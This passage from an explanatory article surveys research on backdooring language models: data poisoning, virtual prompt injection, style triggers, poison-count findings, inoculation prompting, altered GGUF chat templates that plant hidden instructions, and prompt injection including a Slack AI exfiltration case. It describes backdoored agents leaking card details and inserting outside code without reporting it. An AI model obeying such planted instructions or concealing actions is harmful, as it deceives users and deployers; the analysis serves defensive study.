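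The study gives no success rates for an unpoisoned model. This matters for the instruction from ChatGPT, which was meant to make wrong labels plausible and might also mislead an unpoisoned model. The remark about a PhD is unrelated to the tasks, so its 80% success rate is stronger evidence of a planted backdoor.

The poison also affected tasks that the attacker had not poisoned. A model that learned to answer "yes" to film reviews under the poisoned instruction could also answer "yes" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. Xu and colleagues observed this kind of transfer on 15 other datasets. After further instruction tuning on a clean task, the attack's success rate was still 74% to 100%.

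A trigger can also make a model produce specific text instead of a label. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to produce particular toxic strings when given the trigger, and it did so more than 90% of the time. It produced strings of random-looking characters just as reliably.

Training on human ratings and adding clean examples to the prompt both weakened the attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. On hate speech, the attack's success rate was 83% for the base version and 46% for the chat version, which Meta had trained on human ratings of its answers before the poisoning. Adding two clean examples per label to the prompt lowered the chat version's rate further, to 29%. The experiment didn't test whether training on human ratings removes a backdoor that is already there.

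To use this backdoor, an attacker must control the instruction. That is easy in a chat, where users write their own instructions, but the trigger then mostly affects answers that the attacker reads. The attacker gains more from an automated system that lets users supply instructions and acts on the output, such as a moderation tool.

### A topic as the trigger

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, removed the need for anyone to insert a trigger. Their attack, virtual prompt injection, responds to what the user asks about. If *T* is the set of requests on a chosen topic and *p* is an instruction that the attacker wrote, the poisoned model *M* should behave like this:

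*M*(*x*) = the response to *x* followed by *p*, if *x* is in *T*
*M*(*x*) = the response to *x*, otherwise

For example, the topic might be Joe Biden and *p* might be an instruction to describe him negatively. A user who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan then gets the answer an ordinary model would give if *p* were added to the request. *p* is called "virtual" because it never appears in the input.

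To make the training data, the attacker has ChatGPT write varied requests about the topic. A second model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answers each request with *p* attached. The attacker then deletes *p* and keeps the original request with the biased answer. No training example states the rule, so a model trained on these examples has to infer it from the answers.

Yan and colleagues put 520 such examples into the 52,000 used to train Alpaca, an early open model based on Llama. They used ChatGPT to judge the tone of the answers to 200 new requests per topic. The table shows the percentage of negative answers.

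| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, openly told to be negative | Poisoned Alpaca | text-davinci-003, openly told to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

The poisoned model was almost as negative as the model that generated its training answers, and much more negative than a clean Alpaca given the instruction explicitly. Alpaca followed such instructions poorly, but it learned the behaviour when trained on answers that showed it.

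Poisoning the data with 26 examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%, and 52 examples, 0.1% of the data, raised it to 40%. Using more than 520 examples changed the share little further. Some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave no room for a biased answer.

In a second test, the virtual prompt told the model to insert a harmless print statement into any Python code it wrote. The poisoned Alpaca did this in 39.6% of its solutions, compared with 95.7% for text-davinci-003 when it received the instruction openly. The poisoned model rarely did the same in Java, inserting the statement in 3.0% of its solutions.

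The bias made answers about Biden worse, lowering GPT-4's average rating of them from 7.3 to 5.3 on a ten-point scale, but answers to general requests were about as good as before. Yan and colleagues based a defence on this drop in quality. They had ChatGPT rate every training example and removed the low-rated ones, reasoning that an answer written for a longer request tends to fit the shortened one badly. This removed most of the poisoned examples in most of the tests, but it worked less well for positive and negative bias about abortion and for positive bias about Biden.

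Asking Alpaca, after training, to avoid bias had almost no effect on its tone. The same request to a poisoned GPT-3.5 reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

Yan and colleagues also suggest a helpful use of the same method, with reasoning problems as the topic and "think step by step" as the virtual prompt. Users would get better answers without having to ask for them.

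### When the supplier wants the bias

A company that trains and publishes a model could use virtual prompt injection without hiding any examples from its own staff. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in more than 1,000 evaluations. The attacker can poison any share of the fine-tuning data, up to all of it. The attacks and defences include recent ones, but the target was Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, with some further tests on the 13B version.

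GPT-5-nano rated how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model averaged 0.13 on the three topics that Yan and colleagues used. Virtual prompt injection raised this to 0.37, or to 0.48 when each training answer began with a normal response and then turned negative. Two attacks that relied on trigger words reached only about 0.2.

None of the attacks made the model much more positive. The best score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 at the start. Das and colleagues found that the original model assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, which may make a positive bias harder to learn. A simpler reason is that a score of 0.13 has little room to fall before it reaches 0.

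A larger share of poisoned data didn't help virtual prompt injection. For negative answers about OpenAI, the version without the normal response scored 0.51 when 5% of the data was poisoned and 0.49 when all of it was. But with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 2's own answers, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.58. Das and colleagues suggest that virtual prompt injection had an advantage because GPT-4 wrote its training answers.

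They also tested two defences. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. It left much of the negative bias from virtual prompt injection and lowered scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. CleanGen compares the suspect model's token choices with those of a clean reference model and replaces suspicious tokens. It brought the tone close to normal without lowering MMLU scores, but it has to keep two models in memory. The reference model in these tests was the original Llama 2, and a deployer who already has a clean model of the same quality has little reason to use the suspect one.

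*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Phi-4. The trigger is a writing style, such as that of the Bible or a legal text. The attacker supplies a poisoned model to a company that uses it to answer emails or support tickets, then sends a message in the chosen style. The model writes a normal reply and adds a link to the attacker's site, and staff may pass the link on to customers.

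Wei and colleagues planted the rule either in a hidden system prompt or by fine-tuning a small part of the model. On GPT-4, a system prompt with the rule and six examples succeeded 90.0% of the time with the biblical style. The system prompt states the rule in plain words, so this version works only if nobody reads it. When fine-tuning, they added a term to the training loss that rewards the inserted text when the style is present and penalises it otherwise, which raised success rates by about 30% on average. The biblical trigger also worked in applications that the attacker hadn't prepared for, succeeding at least 97.0% of the time and causing false alarms on at most 2.5% of normal inputs.

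A biblical style has an advantage over a topic as a backdoor trigger, because ordinary customers are unlikely to write that way and set off the backdoor by accident. A legal or informal style would appear far more often in real messages.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

Studies of poisoning usually report the share of the data that the attacker controls. If the share decides the outcome, large models are safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need to poison more of it. Yan and colleagues can't determine whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, because they kept the training set the same size, so the two rose together.

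Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, whatever the model's size.

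Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The backdoor works if the model writes nonsense after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity after the trigger and counted a rise of 50 as a clear success.

The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack didn't work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The result was about the same for both models, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one.

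Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

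They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

This makes large models easier to attack than the usual percentages suggest. Someone who can publish a few hundred web pages might get 250 documents into the training data, while poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training text would take 260 million tokens. However, the experiments used a fixed string as the trigger and tested behaviour that no clean example showed. In a clean-label attack such as ProAttack, every additional clean example helps the model learn the label from the text instead of the trigger, so the number of poisoned examples needed may grow with the training set.

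### Fine-tuning without the safety prompt

Training on added text can also protect a model. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new data is harmless. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that how much they weaken depends heavily on the prompt template.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on school maths problems and then gave it 400 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The plain template contains only the markers around the user's message. The safety template adds a system prompt instructing the model to be helpful, honest and safe. The Alpaca template adds a general instruction about completing tasks.

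| Template in fine-tuning | Template in use | Maths problems solved (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| No fine-tuning | Safety | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| Safety | Safety | 33.5 | 18.1 |
| Plain | Safety | 30.0 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca | Alpaca | 33.1 | 46.4 |
| Alpaca | Safety | 21.8 | 1.0 |

Developers normally use the same template during and after fine-tuning, because a mismatch can lower accuracy. In a test by Lyu and colleagues, a model that had a safety prompt at both stages gave more harmful answers than one that never had it. The best results came from leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it afterwards, a method they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". They report similar results for Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and for medical and general instruction data.

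They argue that fine-tuning can teach a model to comply too readily, and that the model is more likely to do so when prompted with the template used in fine-tuning. If the safety prompt never appears with the maths problems during fine-tuning, the model is less likely to learn to comply too readily when that prompt is present.

The separation is incomplete. Fine-tuning with the plain template raised the rate of harmful answers under the Alpaca template from 4.8% to 20.5%, which is higher than the rate under the plain template. A developer who tested only the template used in training would have underestimated the damage. The method also lowers accuracy, from 33.4% to 30.0% with the plain template and from 33.1% to 21.8% with Alpaca's.

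The safety template gave less protection against deliberate attacks. With adversarial text from an automated search, the model fine-tuned on the plain template gave harmful answers 37% of the time under that template and 15% under the safety template. Before fine-tuning, the rate under the safety template was 2%. The deployer also has to be able to enforce the safety template, since anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

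Wang and colleagues (2024) train a model to behave safely when a secret prompt is present. In the terms used for attacks, the secret prompt is the trigger and safe behaviour is the target. Training a hostile backdoor also makes the model's behaviour depend on added text, and the difference is in the purpose of whoever chooses the text and the behaviour.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

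Inoculation prompting is used when training data would teach a model an unwanted trait along with something useful. The developer trains the model on the data with a prompt that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt before deployment. The aim is for the model to associate the trait with the prompt and show it less without one.

Two papers from October 2025 have the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The one subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* includes a small test with harmless traits. The researchers split 3,372 instructions evenly between training and evaluation. In one case, the training answers were both playful and brief, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the playfulness. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as with neutral training but picked up almost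 none of the brevity.

Invented scores can show why this could work. Suppose the untrained model scores 2 for brevity and the training answers score 8. With a neutral prompt, training has to raise the model's score by 6, and much of that increase may remain when the prompt is different. If a request for brevity already raises the score to 7, training has to add only 1. If the request raises it to 9, the training answers are less brief than the model's own, so training lowers the score. The researchers saw a case like this, which they call overinoculation. In general, a prompt's effect on the untrained model predicted the results of training with it.

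An inoculation prompt that fails to bring out the trait before training should therefore protect less. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports such failures in experiments on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as poor medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. The prompts often produced neither the bad advice nor the wider misbehaviour in the original model, perhaps because it refused harmful requests. A model with good safety training may therefore be harder to inoculate. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt and kept the best, which asked the model to play a villainous adviser and had a stronger effect.

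Inoculation suppresses a trait without removing it. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code under a system prompt that called them malicious and evil. They showed no emergent misalignment when they were given no system prompt, or one that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but the bad behaviour returned easily when the system prompt was "You are evil".

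A deployer is unlikely to use that prompt, but some ordinary system prompts, such as "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code", also brought back some of the misbehaviour. Neither mentions malice, though both share their subject with the training data. A developer who tested the model only with its default prompt would have concluded that the training had worked. A customer who then set it up as a secure coding assistant could have brought the behaviour back by accident.

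## Chat templates altered by a distributor

Someone who redistributes an open-weight chat model can plant a backdoor by editing its chat template, without poisoning training data or changing the weights.

### How the model reaches its user

The companies that train open-weight models usually publish them at full precision, in files too large for most personal computers. Other people then upload smaller versions, made by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation). Most of these versions use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, the tokenizer's settings and the chat template into a single file. An inference engine, the software that runs the model, reads the template from the file and applies it automatically.

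According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files across about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. The files contained 3,130 distinct chat templates. About 89.5% of the quantised models on the site used the GGUF format. Many users therefore run a file that the model's maker neither produced nor checked, and they often treat a high download count as a sign that it is safe.

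### What the template produces

Suppose an application holds two messages. The system message *m*₁ is "Answer in one sentence." and the user's message *m*₂ is "What is the capital of Peru?" The template puts a start marker *b* and the name of the role before each message, and an end marker *e* after it. It then opens a third message for the model to complete:

*b* system *m*₁ *e* *b* user *m*₂ *e* *b* assistant

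The model continues this sequence by writing the answer. The template runs on every call, and the user normally sees only the question and the answer.

A chat template can do more than add markers. Legitimate templates use Jinja's conditions and string functions to describe tools or turn on a reasoning mode. A template can use the same features to add a sentence to the system message, and the model will treat that sentence as if the deployer had written it.

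### An instruction that depends on a phrase

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* presents an attack that uses this freedom. Let *T*(*m*) be the sequence that the original template produces from a conversation *m*. The attacker chooses a phrase τ and an instruction π, and replaces *T* with an altered template *T*′:

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*) with π added at the beginning, if the user's latest message contains τ
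*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

The effect resembles that of virtual prompt injection, but here the prompt actually contains the instruction, so an ordinary model only has to follow it.

When the phrase is absent, the model receives exactly the same text as with the original template, so a deployer who tests it on ordinary inputs can't find the backdoor. Comparing the weights with the official ones won't reveal it either. The attacker can pick a phrase that the intended victims tend to write anyway, and so doesn't need to submit any inputs, unlike someone who publishes a poisoned soft prompt and then sends emails containing the trigger.

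### Tests on eighteen models

The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 short factual questions under four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the phrase. In this test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

With both the altered template and the phrase, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. For example, one model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia.

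Adding only the phrase or only the altered template caused no measurable loss, and the larger of the two changes averaged 1.7 percentage points. This is expected, because the altered template produces the original text when the phrase is missing, so any difference with the template alone must be noise.

A separate test used an instruction to include a certain web address in the answer. The table shows results for some of the models as percentages.

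| Model | Accuracy, original template | Accuracy, backdoor triggered | Answers with the address, backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8 | 19.2 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0 | 7.2 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0 | 67.6 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.8 | 4.4 | 100 |
| Average of all eighteen | 89.6 | 14.8 | 91 |

No model produced the address when the backdoor was inactive. The average success rate was 81% when the instruction asked for the address in a form readers wouldn't see, and 68% when it asked for an encoded form.

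Larger models were generally easier to exploit. Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, accuracy under attack fell steadily as size increased. The researchers suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully also follow hidden ones more faithfully, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. This explanation doesn't account for Qwen3 4B, which followed the hidden instruction to include the address every time but still answered two thirds of the questions correctly when told to get them wrong.

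According to the paper's summary, the results hold across four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), but only three of the models ran on all four. Those three models' accuracy under attack was between 2% and 10% on every engine. There is little reason to expect other models to behave differently, since each engine applies the template before the model runs.

### Tests on agents

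An agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as send messages or make payments, so a hidden instruction can affect its actions as well as its text. The researchers tested three models on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, two collections of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel. They added the phrase to the user's request, and the altered template supplied an instruction to carry out an action for the attacker.

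The reported total of 3,868 episodes seems to be for one model, because it equals four conditions with 567 episodes each on AgentDojo plus four with 400 each on Agent Security Bench. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, in per cent.

| Model | AgentDojo, phrase present | Agent Security Bench, phrase absent | Agent Security Bench, phrase present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 60.9 | 3.5 | 83.0 |
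| GPT-OSS 20B | 68.9 | 15.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 | 7.0 | 15.8 |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the phrase was at most 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS sometimes picked the attacker's tool without any hidden instruction, so the backdoor's own effect is about 18 points.

Qwen3 8B reasons at length before it acts. In 46% of its failed AgentDojo episodes, it reasoned only about the user's task, and in another 28% it reached its token limit before it finished reasoning. The researchers call the low attack success rate a side effect of this long reasoning, not a safety property. A deployer would still benefit from it, though an attacker might get around it with a better instruction.

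The researchers also tried four defences from the two collections. These are meant for hostile text in the data an agent reads, such as emails and web pages, whereas a template's instruction arrives in the system prompt. Most made little difference. The main exception was a warning against following other instructions, which reduced the attack's success rate from 83% to 36% on Mistral 8B but also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks. On GPT-OSS, it reduced the rate from 34% to 24%. The paper's claim that the backdoor bypassed every defence is therefore slightly too strong.

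Two demonstrations used real agent software in a closed environment. In one, a web-browsing agent bought goods from a mock shop and sent invented card details to the researchers' own server in all four trials. In the other, a coding agent inserted a reference to outside code into the web application it was building and didn't mention it in its summary of the work. Neither agent did anything unusual in trials without the trigger.

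### BadTemplate: a rule in every prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, also alter the chat template. Their version adds the same instruction to the system prompt of every conversation, which is to give a certain label if the text contains a certain word or sentence. The template doesn't check the user's message for this trigger, so the model has to detect it and apply the rule.

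This makes the backdoor easier to expose, because a deployer who prints the complete input of any conversation will see the rule. The other attack adds nothing until someone writes the phrase. The rule can also affect ordinary inputs. With the word-based rule, Mistral Small's accuracy at detecting spam text messages fell from 77% to 52%, about the same as guessing. In most other cases, accuracy changed by only a few points.

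Wang and colleagues tested six open models and three closed ones on five classification tasks. Their attack success rate also counts texts that already belong to the target class, so even a model without a backdoor scores well above zero. The table shows some of the results for a word trigger, in per cent.

| Model | Film reviews (2 classes) | News topics (4) | Encyclopedia entries (14) | Amazon products (6) |
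|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without a backdoor | 50.0 | 25.0 | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 100 | 93.9 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9 | 76.5 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| Mistral Small | 100 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 16.6 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 47.0 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |

Results vary widely among the open models. On the Amazon task, which has the longest texts, the attack succeeded no more often with Mistral Small than would be expected without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models fail to apply the rule to long texts. In the other attack, the template itself checks for the trigger, so the model's ability to spot it doesn't matter.

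The closed models followed the rule almost perfectly. Only the companies that run these models can replace their chat templates, so Wang and colleagues put the rule directly into the system prompt for these tests. The results show that capable models obey such a rule, but they don't mean that users of Gemini or GPT-4o mini are exposed to altered templates.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues put one, two or three poisoned examples in the prompt instead of a rule. This rarely did much better than chance. With three examples, for instance, Llama 3.1 70B gave the target label to 52% of triggered film reviews. The comparison favours BadTemplate because ICLAttack used more altered examples, and its added sentence worked best at the end of a review, whereas Wang and colleagues placed their triggers at the beginning.

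### Whether anyone has used the attack

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* has four authors. Two work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems and so benefits from concern about new threats, and two work for Fujitsu's research division. The paper's code and results are public, and the basic mechanism is simple enough for others to check. How often attackers would find it useful is much less certain.

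The attack depends on the victim writing the chosen phrase. A common phrase affects more people than a rare one, but somebody is also likely to notice the strange answers sooner and investigate. The attacker can't choose which requests to affect, and may never learn whether the backdoor has worked unless the model sends something back. The attack is easier against agents, because the trigger can be text that comes up during the task, as it was in the mock shop, so the user doesn't have to write it.

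*Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's study for the software company Splunk, examined about 156,000 GGUF models available on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found no sign of real attacks. His program downloaded only the first part of each file, extracted the template and compared it with the one shown on the model's page. After removing duplicates, he had about 50 templates to inspect. The differences were stylistic or came from adapting a model to other software, and he calls the risk "plausible but currently unexploited".

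It isn't clear how thorough that search was. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* counts around 2,600 models with distinct templates in the same month, and Hodgkinson doesn't explain in detail how he reduced his collection to 50. That reduction might have removed an unusual template.

*Canary*, an anonymous audit from 2026, reports 24 malicious templates in a scan of 185,000 models. It says four change the model's behaviour and the other 20 try to run code on the user's computer. The only one of the four that it identifies comes from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may be an experiment. Researchers do upload such files, and those who developed the attack uploaded some and later removed them. *Canary* claims to have no false positives, but it describes its findings as prompts for review and not as verdicts. Even if all four templates change behaviour as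 described, this doesn't show that anyone used them against a victim.

### Templates that run code

The other 20 templates exploit a different kind of flaw. If an engine runs a chat template outside a sandbox (a restricted environment), a malicious template can execute commands on the computer. The attacker may then steal files or take over the machine, regardless of how the model answers.

*CVE-2024-34359 Detail*, an entry in the United States' National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models from Python. The library ran the template in a model's GGUF file without a sandbox. The developers fixed this in 2024.

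Two years later, in April 2026, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned of a similar flaw in SGLang. SGLang's function for ranking documents ran chat templates without a sandbox, so loading a malicious model and using that function could give an attacker control of the server. CERT/CC recommended a sandboxed version of Jinja and had by then received no reply from SGLang's maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests a fix followed.

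A sandbox stops a template from running commands, but it doesn't prevent either of the backdoors described above. These backdoors only add text to the model's input, which an engine has to allow because every chat template does it. Even an engine with all its security updates can therefore run a template that changes the model's answers.

### Checking where a template came from

Automated scans did not flag the altered files that the researchers uploaded to Hugging Face. The researchers reported the problem to the company in June 2025. Within a week, Hugging Face replied that it didn't see this as a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate changes, though it would consider the issue in future versions. It described the problem as a matter of how its site displays templates. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* says that a repository can show a clean template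 online while the downloaded file contains a different one. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

A user can do this by extracting the template from the file and comparing it with the one the model's maker published. The researchers provide a tool that prints the differing lines. They warn that comparing templates across a whole site would produce too many false alarms, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. The comparison is more practical for a single deployer, since an altered template in the study differed from the original by fewer than ten lines. The deployer can also avoid using the bundled template. The server program in llama.cpp, for example, accepts a template from a separate file, such as the maker's own.

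Finding the change may be harder without the original template. Pillar Security says that anyone who reads a template can identify the added logic, but its own staff wrote in a paper that manual inspection often misses a few extra lines among hundreds. Neither publication tested this with human reviewers. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to review 40 altered templates five times each. It flagged them in only 15 of the 200 attempts, and never flagged a clean template. That detection rate is surprisingly low for rules written in plain English, and a newer model might well do better.

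Automatic scanners can look for suspicious combinations, such as a check on the user's words followed by an addition to the system prompt. The researchers believe such a scanner would have caught their own files, but acknowledge that an attacker could disguise the logic. A model hub could combine scanning with human review. The 3,130 distinct templates found in April 2026 cover about 180,000 repositories, so staff could read each template once and concentrate on new ones.

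The researchers also wrote protective templates that remove fake role markers from the user's message and label it as untrusted. With these templates and a system prompt about safety, seven models refused an average of 73% of harmful requests, up from 61%. The templates help against users who try to misuse a model, but a distributor could still replace them.

A digital signature would let users detect such a replacement. OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, lists a November talk by two of the researchers. They have proposed adding chat templates to CycloneDX, a standard for recording software components. Each template would carry a signature and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. A signature only identifies who signed the template, so a dishonest distributor could sign an altered one. The model's maker would have to sign the original template separately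 from the weights, because someone else often produces the GGUF file.

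## Instructions and untrusted text in one prompt

An attacker can gain control through a prompt template without altering it, because the text that fills its slot may contain an instruction. Suppose an online shop uses a chat model to sort its reviews, with the template "Classify the review as positive or negative: {REVIEW}". A customer complains that a kettle leaks, then adds a sentence telling the model to answer "positive". The application puts the whole review into the slot, and the model may obey the added sentence instead of judging the complaint.

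This is a prompt injection, and the customer can carry it out without access to the model, its training data or the template. In the attacks on chat templates, by contrast, a distributor writes the extra instruction into the template. Virtual prompt injection, despite its name, is an attack on the training data.

The model receives the template and the review as one sequence of tokens. A person would take everything after the colon as the review, but nothing in the model enforces that reading. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input. Putting the review in a separate message doesn't enforce a boundary either, because the chat template joins the messages into one sequence.

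Safety training gives little protection, because the injected request can be harmless in itself. Answering "positive" is not dangerous, so there is no reason for the model to refuse.

### From typed text to retrieved documents

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, as David C notes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 statement for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). At first the concern was mostly text that people typed into an application. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) pointed out that attackers can also place instructions in the web pages, emails and documents that many applications retrieve, without using the application themselves. The paper calls this indirect prompt injection and demonstrates it on test applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

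*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Slack AI, an assistant that searches a company's chat messages. The attacker belongs to the company's Slack but can't read a private channel. They create a public channel with no other members and post an instruction there. Later, someone in the private channel asks the assistant to find a confidential message. The search returns both that message and the attacker's instruction, which tells the assistant to produce a link with the confidential text encoded in the address. If the user clicks the link, the text goes to the attacker.

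### What counts as a successful injection

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the attack a formal definition. They are a different team from the one behind the survey of prompting. The application has a target task, with an instruction *s*ₜ and data *x*ₜ. It joins the two and sends them to the model *f*, which returns *f*(*s*ₜ ⊕ *x*ₜ), where ⊕ means joining two texts. The attacker has an injected task, with its own instruction *s*ₑ and data *x*ₑ, and uses some method *A* to build altered data:

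*x̃* = *A*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₑ, *x*ₑ)

The attack succeeds if the application, given *s*ₜ ⊕ *x̃*, carries out the injected task instead of the target task. In the kettle example, *x*ₜ is the complaint, *s*ₑ is the order to print something and *x*ₑ is the word "positive". The attacker can change only the data, and in these experiments doesn't know the application's instruction or which model it uses.

The methods differ in what *A* puts between the real data and the injected task. The simplest method adds nothing. Some add an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. Others add a fake answer to the target task, so that it looks finished and the injected task looks like the next one.

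Liu and colleagues measure success in two ways, both averaged over many pairs of target and injected examples:

attack success value = average of *M*[*f*(*s*ₜ ⊕ *x̃*), *y*ₑ]
matching rate = average of *M*[*f*(*s*ₜ ⊕ *x̃*), *f*(*s*ₑ ⊕ *x*ₑ)]

*M* is the usual score for the injected task, and *y*ₑ is the correct answer to that task. For classification, *M* is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the attacker injects an instruction to classify a second review. That review is negative, but the model would call it positive even if asked directly. If the attacked application answers "positive", the first measure records a failure because the answer is wrong. The second records a success because the model followed the injected instruction as well as it could.

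They tested ten models on seven tasks, including sentiment and spam detection, and used every task both as a target and as an injection. With GPT-4, adding only the injected task to the data gave an average attack success value of 0.62, and also adding a fake answer raised it to 0.70. An attack that combined the methods averaged 0.62 over all ten models, with a matching rate of 0.78. GPT-4 received the instruction as a system message and the data as a user message, so giving the two different roles did not stop the attack.

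Larger models were somewhat easier to attack. The correlation between model size and attack success was 0.63, which is borderline statistically significant with only ten models. But it agrees with the results on altered chat templates, where larger models also followed the attacker's instruction more faithfully.

Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences and found none sufficient. One checks whether the response is a valid answer to the target task. It would catch a spam filter that returned a summary, but it can't help the shop, because "positive" is a valid answer to its task.

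### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language applications use to give commands to databases. A careless website builds a command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor types into a search box, so a visitor who types SQL can add their own command. Chen and colleagues trace the pattern back to early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2,600-hertz tone on the same line that carried the voices. A caller could make free calls by playing that tone into the handset, for instance with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Engineers eventually moved the signals to a separate channel.

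Databases have an equally clean remedy, the parameterised query. The application sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database parses the command without the text, then uses the text only as a value, such as a name to look up in a list. If a visitor types a command to delete the list, the database searches for a name matching that command and finds none.

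David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that it is dangerous to expect the remedy for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. He accepts that the two attacks look alike, since in both a system treats untrusted data as an instruction. But a database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so engineers can build a barrier between the two. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token in a sequence. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

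The description of the model is correct and explains why no existing setting or command provides a barrier, but it doesn't prove that a barrier is impossible. A model that predicts tokens can learn to respond differently to text in different places, as chat models do with system and user messages. However, it learns this from examples, which don't guarantee how it will respond to text that nobody has tried. A parameterised query, by contrast, works for every possible text because of how the database is built.

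For a language model to offer the same protection, the application would have to mark which tokens are data in a way that the data can't imitate, which ordinary software can do. The model would also have to ensure that no data can change which task it performs. This is much harder because the data must still affect the answer. A database can compare a name without interpreting it, but a sentiment classifier has to interpret the words "the kettle leaks" for them to lower its verdict. The same network also processes any instruction in the data to return a positive verdict.

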